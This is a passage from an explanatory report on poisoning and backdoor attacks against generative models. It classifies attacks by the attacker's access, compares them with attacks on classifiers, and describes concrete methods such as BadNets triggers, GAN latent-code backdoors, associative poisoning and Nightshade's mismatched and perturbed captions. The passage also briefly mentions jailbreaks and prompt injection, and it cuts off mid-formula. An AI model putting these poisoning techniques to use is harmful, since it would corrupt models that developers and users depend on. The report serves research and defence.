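# Poisoning attacks on deep generative models: injected data, altered data and corrupted training

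## Generative models and the three points at which training can be poisoned

A deep generative model is a neural network that produces new data, such as images, text or sound, resembling the data it learned from. A classifier instead assigns an input to one of a set of labels. A classifier given a photograph of a panda returns the label "panda" and a confidence score, whereas a generative model that has learned from panda photographs returns a new picture of a panda.

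A poisoning attack changes how a model behaves by interfering with its training. A poisoned image generator may produce slightly worse pictures overall, draw something its developers never intended, or work normally until a user types a certain word. The first known poisoning attack dates from 2006 and targeted software that writes signatures for computer worms, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025). For years almost all the research concerned classifiers, and work on generative models came later. Attackers have many ways to poison generative models, because developers collect much of the training data from the open web and often build on models that somebody else trained.

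### How generative models learn

A neural network computes its output from its input using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a program runs the network on a small batch of samples and computes a loss, a score for how far the result is from the goal. The program then changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats the process with the next batch. Over many batches, the weights gradually encode a mapping from a source to a target.

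For a generative model the goal concerns a whole population of outputs. Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Generative Models on Data*, write it as

$$P_{generated} \approx P_{train} \approx P_{real}$$

The distribution of the training data, $P_{train}$, should match the real-world distribution, $P_{real}$, and the distribution of the model's output, $P_{generated}$, should match $P_{train}$. Tampering with the data spoils the first match, while tampering with the training program can spoil the second even when the dataset is clean.

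**Generative adversarial networks.** A GAN consists of two networks. The generator $G$ turns a latent code $z$, a vector of random numbers usually drawn from a normal distribution, into a sample. The discriminator $D$ takes samples from the training set and from the generator, and outputs an estimate of the probability that each one is real. Training alternates between the two networks on one shared objective:

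$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_{train}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

Training adjusts the discriminator's weights to raise this quantity, which is largest when real samples score near 1 and generated ones near 0. It adjusts the generator's weights to lower the quantity, which happens when generated samples score highly. The generator never receives training images and learns about the data only through the discriminator's scores, so whoever controls the discriminator controls what the generator learns. Developers can discard the discriminator after training.

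**Variational autoencoders.** A VAE runs two networks in series. An encoder compresses an input $x$ into a distribution $Q(z|x)$ over latent codes, and a decoder rebuilds $x$ from a code drawn from that distribution. The loss has two terms:

$$-\mathbb{E}_{z \sim Q(z|x)}[\log P(x|z)] + KL(Q(z|x) \,\|\, P(z))$$

The reconstruction term grows as the decoder's output differs more from the input. The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another) keeps the distribution of codes for each input close to a standard normal distribution $P(z)$. This lets developers generate a plausible new sample without the encoder, by drawing a code from $P(z)$ and decoding it. Without the KL term, the encoder could scatter its codes anywhere, and a code picked at random would probably decode to nonsense.

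**Paired image translation.** These models take an image as input and return a changed version of it. They are conditional models, meaning that the output depends on something the user supplies. The training set consists of pairs $(a, b)$, for instance a street photograph with raindrops on the lens and the same view without them. A common loss adds a pixel-by-pixel comparison to a GAN's adversarial loss:

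$$\mathbb{E}_{(a,b)}\|b - G(a)\|_1 + \lambda L_{GAN}$$

The comparison ties each output to its own partner image. The adversarial part, with weight $\lambda$, makes the output look realistic overall.

**Diffusion models.** A diffusion model learns to remove noise. The training program takes a clean sample $x_0$, picks a step $t$ at random and mixes in Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ on a fixed schedule:

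$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\, \epsilon$$

The coefficient $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 at the earliest steps to nearly 0 at the last, where $x_t$ is almost pure noise. The network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives $x_t$, the step number and, in a text-to-image model, a prompt $c$ that a text encoder has turned into numbers. The loss is the error in its estimate of the noise:

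$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\|^2$$

The model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of the estimated noise at each step.

**Autoregressive language models.** A language model of this type produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Its loss on a training text $x_1, \dots, x_n$ is

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

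which is low when the model gave high probability to each token that actually came next. Chatbot developers then train further. Vassilev and colleagues sketch the pipeline behind InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. It begins with raw internet text, continues with a small set of model answers, and ends with reinforcement learning against a reward model that has learned from human comparisons of answers. Every stage has its own data, and attackers can aim at any of them.

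The five families differ in their sources and targets. They also differ in how sources are paired with targets, which matters a good deal for poisoning.

| Family | Source | Target | What pairs them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GAN | Latent code | Any sample that could pass for training data | Nothing fixes individual pairs |
| VAE | Input sample (when generating: latent code) | The same sample (when generating: a plausible new one) | The training program, which reuses the input as the target |
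| Paired translation | Input image | Partner image | The dataset |
| Diffusion | Noisy sample, step number, any prompt | The added noise, and through it the clean sample | The training program for the noise, the dataset for the prompt |
| Language model | Preceding text | Next token | The dataset |

An attacker who has access only to the data can change only the pairings it contains. In paired translation, editing image files is enough. Ding and colleagues did this in their traffic-light attack, pairing red lights with green ones. A GAN's latent codes are not in the dataset, so editing the files cannot attach a chosen image to a chosen code. To do that, Salem and colleagues changed the training itself by adding a second discriminator.

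### Attacks on a finished model

In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the weights alone and gives a trained model a misleading input, called an adversarial example. Sun and colleagues describe an evasion attack on GANs by Pasquini and colleagues, which searches for a latent code whose output is close to a picture the attacker has chosen. A penalty term keeps the code's statistical moments (its mean, variance and so on) near those of ordinary random codes, so a defender who checks whether incoming codes look random has no reason to reject it. The attack doesn't change the generator, and the next user who draws a random code gets an ordinary picture. Poisoning changes the weights themselves, so every copy of the model is affected.

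Some input attacks are specific to language models. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around restrictions on the model's output. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in a web page or document that the model reads while it is working. Some researchers use the term "knowledge poisoning" when an attacker corrupts the document store from which a chatbot retrieves passages, but under the definition above this is an attack on inputs, because it doesn't change the model's weights.

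The distinction weakens when a model keeps learning from its users, because each message is then both an input and a training sample. Vassilev and colleagues give Microsoft's chatbot Tay as the first real-world example of poisoning. Tay updated itself from its conversations in real time. Microsoft released it on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew it less than 24 hours later.

### Triggers and backdoors

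A trigger is a pattern in the input that switches malicious behaviour on. It can be a coloured square in the corner of an image, a phrase in a prompt or a particular value in a latent code. A backdoor is malicious behaviour that appears only when the trigger is present. If $M$ is the model's mapping, Sun and colleagues express a backdoor as two conditions that hold together:

$$M(\text{source} \mid \text{trigger}) = \text{malicious output}$$
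$$M(\text{source} \mid \text{no trigger}) = \text{normal output}$$

The hidden mapping is called a by-product task because the model learns it alongside the intended one. A by-product task can operate without a trigger. For example, an image-translation model can remove raindrops from every picture and also turn every red light green.

The idea of a backdoor attack came from work on classifiers. In 2017 Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images and changed those images' labels to a class of their choosing. The classifier learned to assign other images with the patch to that class. In such an attack, someone interferes with training, and later an input containing the trigger (here, the patch) reaches the model. Vassilev and colleagues note that among attacks on predictive systems, only backdoor attacks require control over both training data and test inputs.

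A trigger also has to be rare in normal use. Otherwise the malicious behaviour would keep turning up by accident, and users would become suspicious. The GAN attack by Salem and colleagues meets this condition in a blunt way, by setting the last entry of the latent code to a value such as −100, which a standard normal distribution will in practice never produce. (Some authors write "trojan" for a backdoored model or for the trigger itself. NIST's glossary allows the word to stand in for "backdoor pattern", its own term for a trigger.)

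### Three kinds of access

Triggers relate to the attacker's goal. Attacks are also usually classified by how the attacker gets in, which can happen at three points. Suppose a company trains a generator of street scenes on photographs that volunteers upload.

**Data injection** requires only the ability to add samples. The attacker uploads photographs like any other volunteer, without seeing or changing anyone else's. In *Threat Modeling for AI*, Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025), who work at Intel, define this as a separate capability, "contribute", which means writing without reading. They call it "uniquely prevalent, and devastating, for AI". Security analysts conventionally ask whether an intruder can read or modify an asset, so an upload form that works as designed can look harmless to them.

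**Data manipulation** requires access to the training set itself. An attacker who has got into the company's storage can read, alter or delete the photographs. This makes possible attacks that uploading alone cannot achieve, such as deleting every picture of a cyclist so that the model cannot learn what cyclists look like. Reading the data also helps the attacker fit the changes to what is already there.

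**Logic corruption** requires the attacker to control the learning procedure. The attacker changes the loss function, the architecture or how the program samples noise, and may leave the training photographs unchanged.

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) point out in *SoK* that an attacker with unlimited control over training can make the model learn anything, so showing that logic corruption can produce some bad behaviour establishes very little. Experiments can, however, test whether the corrupted model still passes for a sound one. This matters in practice because many developers pay others to train their models or download trained models, and in both cases they receive the weights without having seen the training.

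Injection is the weakest form of access and by far the easiest to get. This probably explains an apparent tension in the NIST report. Vassilev and colleagues write that poisoning attacks are hard to mount in the real world because they require control over training. They also write that an adversary with limited money could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers use. Poisoning is much harder for someone who has to break into a company's storage or training code than for someone who only has to publish something the company will collect.

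### How the scheme reached generative models

The three terms come from a general survey of machine learning security, in which Papernot and colleagues described two broad strategies for altering a model during training. The first is to change the data, by inserting samples ("injection") or editing existing ones ("modification"). The second is to tamper with the learning algorithm, which they called logic corruption and judged very hard to defend against. The poisoning research they found dealt almost exclusively with classifiers.

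*Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (Chakraborty, Alam and colleagues, 2018) kept the vocabulary but expanded the two strategies to three and introduced the ordering by the adversary's access. An adversary who injects data has no access to the existing data or the algorithm. One who modifies data has full access to the data but none to the algorithm. In logic corruption, the adversary can tamper with the algorithm.

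*Security and Privacy for Artificial Intelligence* (Oseni, Moustafa and colleagues, 2020) lists sixteen surveys from 2018 to 2020 and classifies the main subject of each as machine learning, deep learning or supervised learning. None was devoted to generative models. A year later, Sun and colleagues wrote what they believed to be the first such survey, covering GANs and VAEs. They changed "modification" to "manipulation" and defined the scheme in terms of the mapping from source to target. In their version, an attacker can add to the data from which the model learns this mapping, alter the attributes of those data, or disrupt the learning itself.

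Sun and colleagues' review found only two papers on poisoning generative models, compared with seven on evasion and six on membership inference (working out whether a given sample was in the training set). Ding and colleagues' traffic-light attack was the only example of data manipulation, and Salem and colleagues' attacks on autoencoders and GANs were the only example of logic corruption. There were no studies of data injection. Sun and colleagues expected it to work because malicious samples would pull the training distribution away from the real one and the model would learn the wrong distribution, but they said this needed testing. A few hundred malicious images among millions would barely shift the overall distribution, and only an experiment can show whether such a small shift changes what the model produces.

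### Where the categories overlap

The same act can be modification or injection, depending on how much of the data one considers. An attacker who alters some pixels in an ordinary photograph and uploads the result has modified an image, but every sample already in the training set is untouched. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues work through a similar case, in which a dataset combines a source the attacker controls with one the attacker cannot read. The attacker can change data in the controlled source but can only add to the combined dataset.

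Attacks on datasets that consist of web addresses are also hard to classify as altering or injecting data. A publisher distributes a list of links, and each developer downloads whatever the links lead to. An attacker who buys some of the expired domains on the list can replace what used to be there. In one sense, this alters existing samples. But like someone who contributes data, the attacker needs no access to the rest of the collection or to any developer's copy of it.

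An attacker can also change the training data without changing the stored dataset. Training programs routinely crop, flip or recolour images just before use, a step called augmentation, and do not save the results. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues point out that training normally needs only read access to the stored data. An attacker inside the training program can therefore feed the model samples that exist in memory for a fraction of a second, and anyone who later inspects the files will find nothing wrong. Salem and colleagues attacked autoencoders this way. Training ran normally except in several batches, where the program used an image with a trigger and a loss that rewarded the model for outputting a different picture. Sun and colleagues discuss this attack under the heading of attacks on datasets, although it left the dataset unchanged.

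From here on, this report classifies each attack by the least access it needs, which makes all these cases manageable. An attack that succeeds with added samples alone is injection, even if the samples are doctored photographs or the experimenters controlled the whole training set. The attack through purchased web domains is also injection. An attack that makes a change in memory, but would have worked equally well by editing the stored files, needs no access to the program and is manipulation at most. Salem and colleagues' attack on autoencoders remains logic corruption because an autoencoder's target is its own input, so editing the stored images cannot train it to reconstruct an image as something else.

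Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues also describe each attack by the minimum capability it requires. They observe that when a variant needs weaker access, researchers publish it as a new attack. An attack's classification therefore depends on what researchers have demonstrated so far. An attack shown only with altered pairs counts as manipulation until someone gets the same result by adding pairs.

### NIST's taxonomy

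NIST AI 100-2, the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, is the closest thing to an official vocabulary for attacks on AI systems. NIST issued an earlier version in January 2024 and restructured the part on generative AI for the 2025 edition. The main division is between predictive AI, which covers classifiers and models that predict a number, and generative AI, which includes GANs, diffusion models and language models. Within each category, attacks are sorted by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the model's life. The goals in both categories include making a system unavailable, making it misbehave and extracting private information. The generative category adds misuse, which means getting around limits on what the system may produce.

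On poisoning, NIST differs most from the three-part scheme in not separating injection from manipulation. It uses a single capability, "training data control", for both inserting and modifying samples. This is reasonable for a document about managing risk, since much of the advice applies to both: checking where data came from, verifying downloads against published hashes, and filtering out suspicious samples. But it obscures the difference in access between someone who can only publish a website and someone who has broken into the storage system, and makes it harder to say who could carry out a given attack.

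NIST describes how modern generative models are put together in more detail than Sun and colleagues do. It treats poisoning as a supply-chain problem, in which data, pre-trained models and software may each come from a different organisation. Its separate category of "model poisoning" covers an attacker who publishes a pre-trained model with a backdoor and waits for others to build on it. The three-part scheme has no separate place for this attacker, who controlled the whole of training and could have used any of the three methods. NIST's glossary has two different definitions of model poisoning, one based on modifying the training process and the other on control over the model's parameters.

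Logic corruption has the least certain place in the document. Vassilev and colleagues list six attacker capabilities for predictive AI, and one of them, "source code control", closely matches logic corruption. An attacker with this capability modifies the code of the learning algorithm, for example its random number generator or a third-party library. They cite an attack that lowers a classifier's accuracy on chosen classes by manipulating the randomness in dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training. For generative AI they list four capabilities: control of training data, control of the model, control of outside resources that the model reads, and the ability to send queries. This list omits source code control, although the discussion of supply chains partly covers it. Yet training a generative model depends on random numbers at least as heavily as training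 a classifier does. A GAN's latent codes, the codes that a VAE samples and the noise in every step of diffusion training all come from a random number generator.

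## How poisoning a generator differs from poisoning a classifier

Researchers developed most of the ideas about poisoning by studying classifiers. Some of these ideas apply directly to generative models, but others don't make sense when the output is an image or a paragraph instead of a label.

### Poisoning a classifier

A classifier divides the space of possible inputs into regions, one for each label. An attacker can move the border between two regions, called a decision boundary, by adding training points with false labels. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) showed how far a single point can move it. A support vector machine (SVM) is an older kind of classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest margin between two classes. Only points on or inside the margin, or on the wrong side of the boundary, affect where the boundary lies,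 so one badly placed point can move it a lot.

The attack starts from a copy of an ordinary training point with its label flipped. The attacker trains the SVM with this point included, measures the loss on separate validation data, and calculates which small movement of the point would raise that loss fastest. The attacker can calculate this because the SVM's solution changes smoothly as the point moves. The attacker then moves the point one step, updates the SVM and repeats until the loss stops rising. On pairs of handwritten digits (7 against 1, 9 against 8, 4 against 0), one such point raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%, much more than a random label flip did. The attack also changes how the digit looks; for example, the foot of a 7 straightens until the digit resembles a 1. But these runs used only 100 training images, so one point was about 1% of the data. Biggio and colleagues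 also assumed that the attacker knew the training set and the algorithm.

Anyone who tests such a classifier on ordinary inputs will notice the errors. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, avoided this with a backdoor attack. Their trigger was at first a bright pixel or a small pattern in the corner of a handwritten digit. They stamped it on copies of training images, mislabelled the copies and added them to the original training set. In one version, they labelled every stamped digit as the next digit up. The network gave the attacker's label to more than 99% of stamped test images, while its error on clean images was 0.48%, against 0.50% for an unpoisoned network.

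They then repeated the attack on US traffic signs, with triggers the size of a Post-it note. The poisoned networks classified 90–94% of stop signs with a trigger as speed-limit signs. Average accuracy on clean signs was 90.0% for the unpoisoned network and between 87.1% and 90.2% for the poisoned ones, so the attack sometimes reduced it noticeably. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified a photograph of it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

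The attacker in *BadNets* runs the whole training process, and Gu and colleagues had to adjust settings such as the step size to get training to converge in some of the digit experiments. Still, the backdoor came mostly from the added images. Later in 2017, Chen and colleagues implanted a backdoor through data injection alone, using a small number of poisoned samples and no access to the model.

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, sort later attacks by what the attacker changes: only the labels, only the inputs, or both. An attack that changes only the inputs is called a "clean-label" attack, because every image still has a correct label. In one common version, feature collision, the attacker slightly alters an image of one class until the network's internal representation of it is close to that of a chosen target image. After training, the network tends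 to give the target image that class's label. *BadNets* is easier to catch, because a person looking through the data can see a stop sign labelled "speed limit". *Data-Chain Backdoor* (2025), a paper on poisoned synthetic data, calls clean-label backdoors the dominant threat model today. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) cites a shared benchmark in which attack results varied substantially with the training protocol, the architecture and the dataset.

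### False labels, false pairs and false distributions

A classifier learns from data-label pairs, and poisoning it means breaking the link between the two. In *Poisoning Attack on Deep Generative Models in Autonomous Driving*, Ding, Tian and colleagues contrast this with image translation, where a model learns from data-data pairs, such as the red and green lights in their attack. An attacker can then specify every pixel of the wrong output, rather than only choosing a wrong label from a list.

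The training set of an unconditional generator doesn't contain pairs. Every sample in it counts as an example of correct output, so the attacker has to falsify the distribution itself. Adding malicious samples is the obvious way to do this, but Mohus, Li and Yang (2025), in *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*, found a less obvious one. They changed which features occur together while keeping the frequency of each feature the same. Let $P_{ij}$ be the share of samples in which the first feature has value $i$ and the second has value $j$. The attack replaces samples so that

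$$P_{00} \to P_{00} + \varepsilon, \quad P_{01} \to P_{01} - \varepsilon, \quad P_{10} \to P_{10} - \varepsilon, \quad P_{11} \to P_{11} + \varepsilon$$

The additions and subtractions cancel for each feature separately, so anyone who counts features one at a time sees no change.

In the training set of celebrity faces used by Mohus and colleagues, 13% of the faces were male with high cheekbones and 29% were male without them. The strongest possible attack replaces samples until no men without high cheekbones remain. By the usual formula, this moves the correlation between the two features from about −0.25 to about 0.94. A GAN trained on the poisoned set produced faces with a correlation of 0.44, compared with −0.14 for a GAN trained on the clean set. For a diffusion model, the correlation rose only from −0.06 to 0.16. Mohus and colleagues attribute the shortfall to generators fitting their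 training distribution imperfectly and to mistakes by the automatic classifiers that labelled the generated faces. This attack replaced 58% of the training set, far more than most attackers could. In a separate experiment on a different pair of features, the shift became statistically significant once the attacker controlled more than 10% of the data.

Language models are less distinct from classifiers than other generators are, because predicting the next token from a fixed list is formally classification, and a poisoned document acts as a long series of false labels. They differ from classifiers when they generate text, since each token the model picks becomes part of its next input, and a sequence of these choices can produce any text.

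### What a poisoned model can output

The sign classifier in *BadNets* had only three labels, so an attacker could only make it answer stop, speed limit or warning. Ding and colleagues argue that poisoning a classifier can therefore only distort its original goal, whereas a generative model's by-product task can be unrelated to its intended one. For example, in *The Devil is in the GAN*, Rawat, Levacher and Sinn (2021) trained a generator of handwritten digits to produce a cartoon devil's face when it received one particular latent code.

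The argument is right about the range of outputs, but it is easy to overstate. Classifiers can also learn a second mapping, as did the network that turned every stamped digit into the next one up. A short list of labels doesn't limit the harm either, as the stop sign example shows. With a generator, the attacker gains content that can be harmful in itself. Rawat and colleagues mention offensive images, hate speech and personal information about real people.

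### The mixture argument

Suppose that an attacker adds $p$ malicious samples to $n$ clean ones. The training distribution is now a mixture:

$$m(x) = \frac{n}{n+p}\, P_{clean}(x) + \frac{p}{n+p}\, P_{target}(x)$$

A model that assigns probability $q(x)$ to each sample, and trains by maximising the likelihood of the data, has an expected loss of

$$-\mathbb{E}_{x \sim m}[\log q(x)] = H(m) + KL(m \,\|\, q)$$

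The entropy $H(m)$ depends only on the data. The KL term is zero when $q = m$ and positive otherwise, so the best possible model reproduces the mixture. A random output from that model is malicious with probability $p/(p+n)$. An ideal GAN gives the same result, because at equilibrium the generator's distribution equals the training distribution.

This makes it hard for an attacker to go unnoticed without a trigger because, in theory, the malicious output appears in ordinary use as often as the poison appears in the training data. A hundred malicious images added to a million clean ones would produce one malicious output in about 10,000. Real training doesn't follow this proportion exactly. In Rawat and colleagues' experiments with GANs, the poison had to make up at least 10% of the training set before the model produced reasonable versions of the target, and by then the ordinary output had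 got worse and training had become unstable.

The argument assumes that the model is flexible enough to represent the mixture. To see what happens otherwise, suppose that the data are single numbers, with 90% drawn from a normal distribution $N(0,1)$ and 10%, the poison, from $N(10,1)$. A flexible model learns both humps and outputs a value near 10 one time in ten. Its other outputs are as good as before. Now suppose that the model can only represent a single normal distribution. The best fit has the mean and variance of the whole mixture:

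$$\mu = 0.9 \cdot 0 + 0.1 \cdot 10 = 1$$
$$\sigma^2 = 1 + 0.9\,(0-1)^2 + 0.1\,(10-1)^2 = 10$$

| Share of outputs | Clean model | Flexible poisoned model | Single normal distribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below −3 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 10.3% |
| −3 to 3 | 99.7% | 89.8% | 63.4% |
| 3 to 7 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 23.5% |
| Above 7 | 0.0% | 10.0% | 2.9% |

The poison distorts all of the rigid model's output, though the model rarely produces what the attacker injected. Almost a quarter of the output falls between 3 and 7, where there is hardly any training data, clean or poisoned, and a tenth falls below −3, on the side away from the poison.

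Suppose an attacker poisons a classifier that sorts numbers into "small" and "large" by adding training points near 10 labelled "small". A flexible classifier will learn the wrong label for that neighbourhood if the false labels outnumber the true ones there, but it will make the error only on inputs near 10. A user whose inputs come from $N(0,1)$ will in practice never see it, since the chance of a value above 7 is about one in a trillion. A rigid classifier can go wrong elsewhere too, which is how one point did so much damage to an SVM. How often a poisoned classifier fails therefore depends on the inputs it is given, whereas an unconditional generator draws its own samples and will produce the bad ones sooner or later.

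A small share of poisoned data also affects the two kinds of model differently. If 10% of the labels in some region of the input space are false, a classifier that has learned the proportions correctly still returns the majority label every time. A generator samples from the distribution it has learned, so it produces the minority output one time in ten. A language model can behave either way, depending on whether each token is the most probable one or is picked at random according to the probabilities.

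For a conditional model, the mixture argument applies separately to each condition. If $n_c$ clean samples and $p_c$ malicious ones share a prompt $c$, the ideal malicious rate for that prompt is $p_c/(p_c+n_c)$. Even a huge dataset may contain few images for any one prompt, a property called concept sparsity. A hundred malicious images are only 0.01% of a million-image dataset, but they could make up half the training data for the prompt the attacker targets.

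### Triggers in latent codes and prompts

An attacker can place a classifier's trigger where a camera will see it, as Gu and colleagues did with their Post-it note. An attacker has no similar way to trigger a GAN, because the user's software normally draws the latent code at random.

Rawat and colleagues consider attackers with different amounts of influence over the latent code: control of all of it, control of some entries, knowledge of the random seed, or no influence. Knowing the seed is plausible because someone who publishes a backdoored model can also publish example code that sets the random number generator to a fixed state. They will then know which latent codes come up for users who run the example unchanged.

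They also prove that if the target outputs lie outside the normal data distribution and the model is to look perfectly clean in ordinary use, random sampling must have zero probability of hitting the trigger. A single point in a continuous distribution meets this condition, but then the backdoor has no realistic chance of activating unless the attacker can influence the latent code.

With a text-to-image model or a chatbot, the trigger can be a word or phrase in the prompt, and users may type it without knowing what it does. This probably makes prompt triggers the more serious threat in practice.

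### Measuring the damage

Researchers can judge a backdoored classifier mostly by its accuracy on clean inputs and the percentage of triggered inputs that receive the attacker's label. They have no list of right answers for scoring a generator, so they use several partial measures.

The usual one for images is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). A program passes real and generated images through a network trained for image classification, records the features that the network computes, and compares the means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of the two sets:

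$$FID = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

A lower score is better. The number example shows one weakness of this measure. Both poisoned models have mean 1 and variance 10, so if the numbers serve as the features, both are the same distance from the clean data, $1 + (\sqrt{10} - 1)^2 \approx 5.7$. Yet one model produces normal output nine times out of ten, while the other's output is distorted throughout. Both get a perfect score of zero when compared with the poisoned training set, and Mohus and colleagues note that a victim would realistically make this comparison because they would have no clean set.

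FID is also nearly insensitive to backdoors, because random samples almost never contain the trigger. One of Rawat and colleagues' backdoored digit generators had an FID of 7.04, slightly better than the clean model's 7.68. Associative poisoning also barely changed FID, even where it greatly changed the correlations.

Attack fidelity needs its own measure. When the attacker wants one exact picture, researchers can use the squared pixel difference between that picture and the triggered output, which Rawat and colleagues call "target distortion". This doesn't work when the attacker wants a style, a person's likeness or a slanted opinion, so researchers then use image-similarity scores, automatic classifiers or human raters. For text, they often report perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which measures how well a model predicts ordinary writing. A language model with a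 backdoor can have normal perplexity for the same reason that a backdoored GAN can have a normal FID.

Random variation between training runs adds to the difficulty. Mohus and colleagues trained ten models with different random seeds for each configuration, at four to eight days of GPU time per model, to separate the effect of the poison from chance. A company that has downloaded a single model has no clean twins to compare it with. (Classifiers are only relatively easy to assess. Zhao and colleagues consider existing metrics often too weak to capture the subtler effects of poisoning on deep networks in general.)

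### When the output becomes training data

A classifier's label usually feeds into a decision, but developers often use a generator's output to train other models, such as when they have too few real images or when medical records are too private to share. A poisoned generator can then pass a backdoor on to classifiers that learn from its images. Rawat and colleagues argue that even the possibility of this is harmful, because a company that discovers a backdoor in its generator may be unable to show that no malicious sample entered its other training sets. In the worst case, it would have to scrap every application built on those sets.

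Poisoning a generative model is different from model collapse, the decline in quality when generative models train repeatedly on generated data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) distinguishes the two by intent, because in poisoning an attacker designs the bad samples for a purpose.

### What generators and classifiers share

A GAN's discriminator is a classifier with two labels, "real" and "generated". The training program labels everything in the dataset "real", including any images an attacker has injected. An injected image therefore has a false label, as in the attack on the SVM, but here the victim's own software supplies the label. The discriminator learns to classify such images as real, and the generator learns to make them.

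Generators and classifiers both depend on more data than anyone can check, often including data from strangers. Both are usually large networks, which, as Zhao and colleagues point out, can memorise odd samples without getting noticeably worse at anything else. Gu and colleagues saw this inside their traffic-sign network, where three groups of neurons responded only to images with the trigger. Ding and colleagues tried defences that look for such traces in classifiers against their own attack on generators, but these defences were not effective.

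## Injecting samples into the training data of image generators

Data injection works poorly against a GAN. Rawat and colleagues needed a poisoning rate of at least 10%, which is high. For 70,000 handwritten digits, the size of the dataset in their main experiments, that rate means adding almost 7,800 images. The figure is only a rough guide because they don't break it down by dataset.

By the mixture argument, a poisoning rate high enough for a good likeness is also high enough for users to notice. A GAN's generator is a continuous function of the latent code, so if some codes produce digits and others produce a devil's face, some codes in between must produce images that are neither. This may be one reason the ordinary output got worse.

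To corrupt how a text-to-image model responds to one word, an attacker only has to outweigh the training images from which it learns that word. Because of concept sparsity, these are a small fraction of the hundreds of millions of images in the training set. The attacker therefore doesn't need to supply 10% of the whole set, which few could do.

### Concept sparsity

In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) counted the images associated with each concept in LAION-Aesthetic, an open dataset of 600 million captioned images from the web. They treated the nouns in the captions as concepts. Over 92% of the concepts each appeared with less than 0.04% of the images, or 240,000. The shares were small even for words that people often use in prompts: 0.22% for "night", 0.049% for "dragon" and 0.0087% (about 52,000 images) for "alien".

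A word count understates how much clean data an attacker must compete with, because pictures of puppies and wolves also help teach a model what a dog looks like. Shan and colleagues therefore made a second count that included related words (those a text encoder represents by nearby vectors). This raised the share of images for "portrait" from 0.17% to 3.28%, but "alien" only reached 0.012%, and more than 92% of concepts still had under 0.2% each. When the researchers attacked 15 objects of varying rarity, the rarer ones were easier to corrupt, and the second count predicted success better than the first.

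### Mismatched captions

The first attack in *Nightshade* used false captions. To corrupt the concept "dog", the researchers paired captions that mention dogs with pictures of cats. They attacked 121 concepts this way, 91 of them objects and 30 art styles.

The experiments covered two kinds of training. The first trained a latent diffusion model from scratch on 1 million captioned images. This type of model adds and removes noise in a compressed version of the image instead of working on the pixels. The second continued training three finished open models, Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) and DeepFloyd, on 100,000 new images each. Companies often update their models this way because starting again is expensive.

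Each poisoned model then generated 1,000 images of the concept under attack. CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, classified each image as one of the known concepts, and the attack counted as successful if that was not the attacked concept. Clean models scored below 8% on this measure. The researchers also asked 185 people to rate how accurately the prompt described the images, and counted the two lowest of the five ratings as successes.

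The model trained from scratch was trained on an average of 2,260 clean images per concept. When 500 mismatched pairs were added, the attack succeeded 77% of the time according to CLIP and 82% according to the human raters. With 1,000 pairs, the rates were 92% and 98%. The finished models had been trained on an average of 986,000 related images per concept, yet 750 pairs corrupted about 85% of their images and 1,000 pairs more than 90%. Styles were easier to corrupt than objects, probably because a style fills the whole picture.

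These rates are much higher than expected from the mixture argument. If a model reproduced the proportions in its training data, 500 poisoned images and 2,260 clean ones would spoil about 18% of the output. Part of the gap comes from how the researchers counted. The 2,260 images include those with related words, so fewer have the exact word in the prompt, and a dog too garbled for CLIP to recognise counts as a success even if it looks nothing like a cat. But each poisoned image also seems to have had more influence than each clean one, and the second attack exploits this.

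### Altered images that look normal

A developer can catch mismatched pairs fairly easily with a program that scores how well each caption fits its image. In tests by Shan and colleagues, such a program found 89% of the mismatched pairs and wrongly flagged 10% of clean ones. The researchers designed their attack, Nightshade, to pass this kind of check and to need fewer samples.

The attack needs fewer samples because its samples are consistent with each other. Ordinary pictures of dogs differ in breed, pose, lighting and background, and their captions mention many other things. Training on each picture therefore changes the model's weights in a somewhat different direction, and many of the changes cancel out. The poisoned samples use captions that concentrate on the target word, and they all train the model to associate that word with the most typical form of one other concept.

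A few samples that pull the weights in the same direction could outweigh many that pull in random directions. As an idealised example, suppose every sample pulls with the same strength. If 100 pulls share a direction, their total strength is 100. If the directions are random, $n$ pulls have a total strength of only about $\sqrt{n}$, so it takes 10,000 of them to reach 100. Real pictures of dogs have something in common, so the true advantage is smaller. But a model that already draws dogs well has little left to learn from more dogs, and much of the remaining pull comes from incidental details.

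To hide the mismatch, the researchers started with a real photograph $x$ of a dog and a generated picture $x_a$ of a cat, and looked for a small change $\delta$ to the photograph that solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; D\big(F(x+\delta),\, F(x_a)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\| \le p$$

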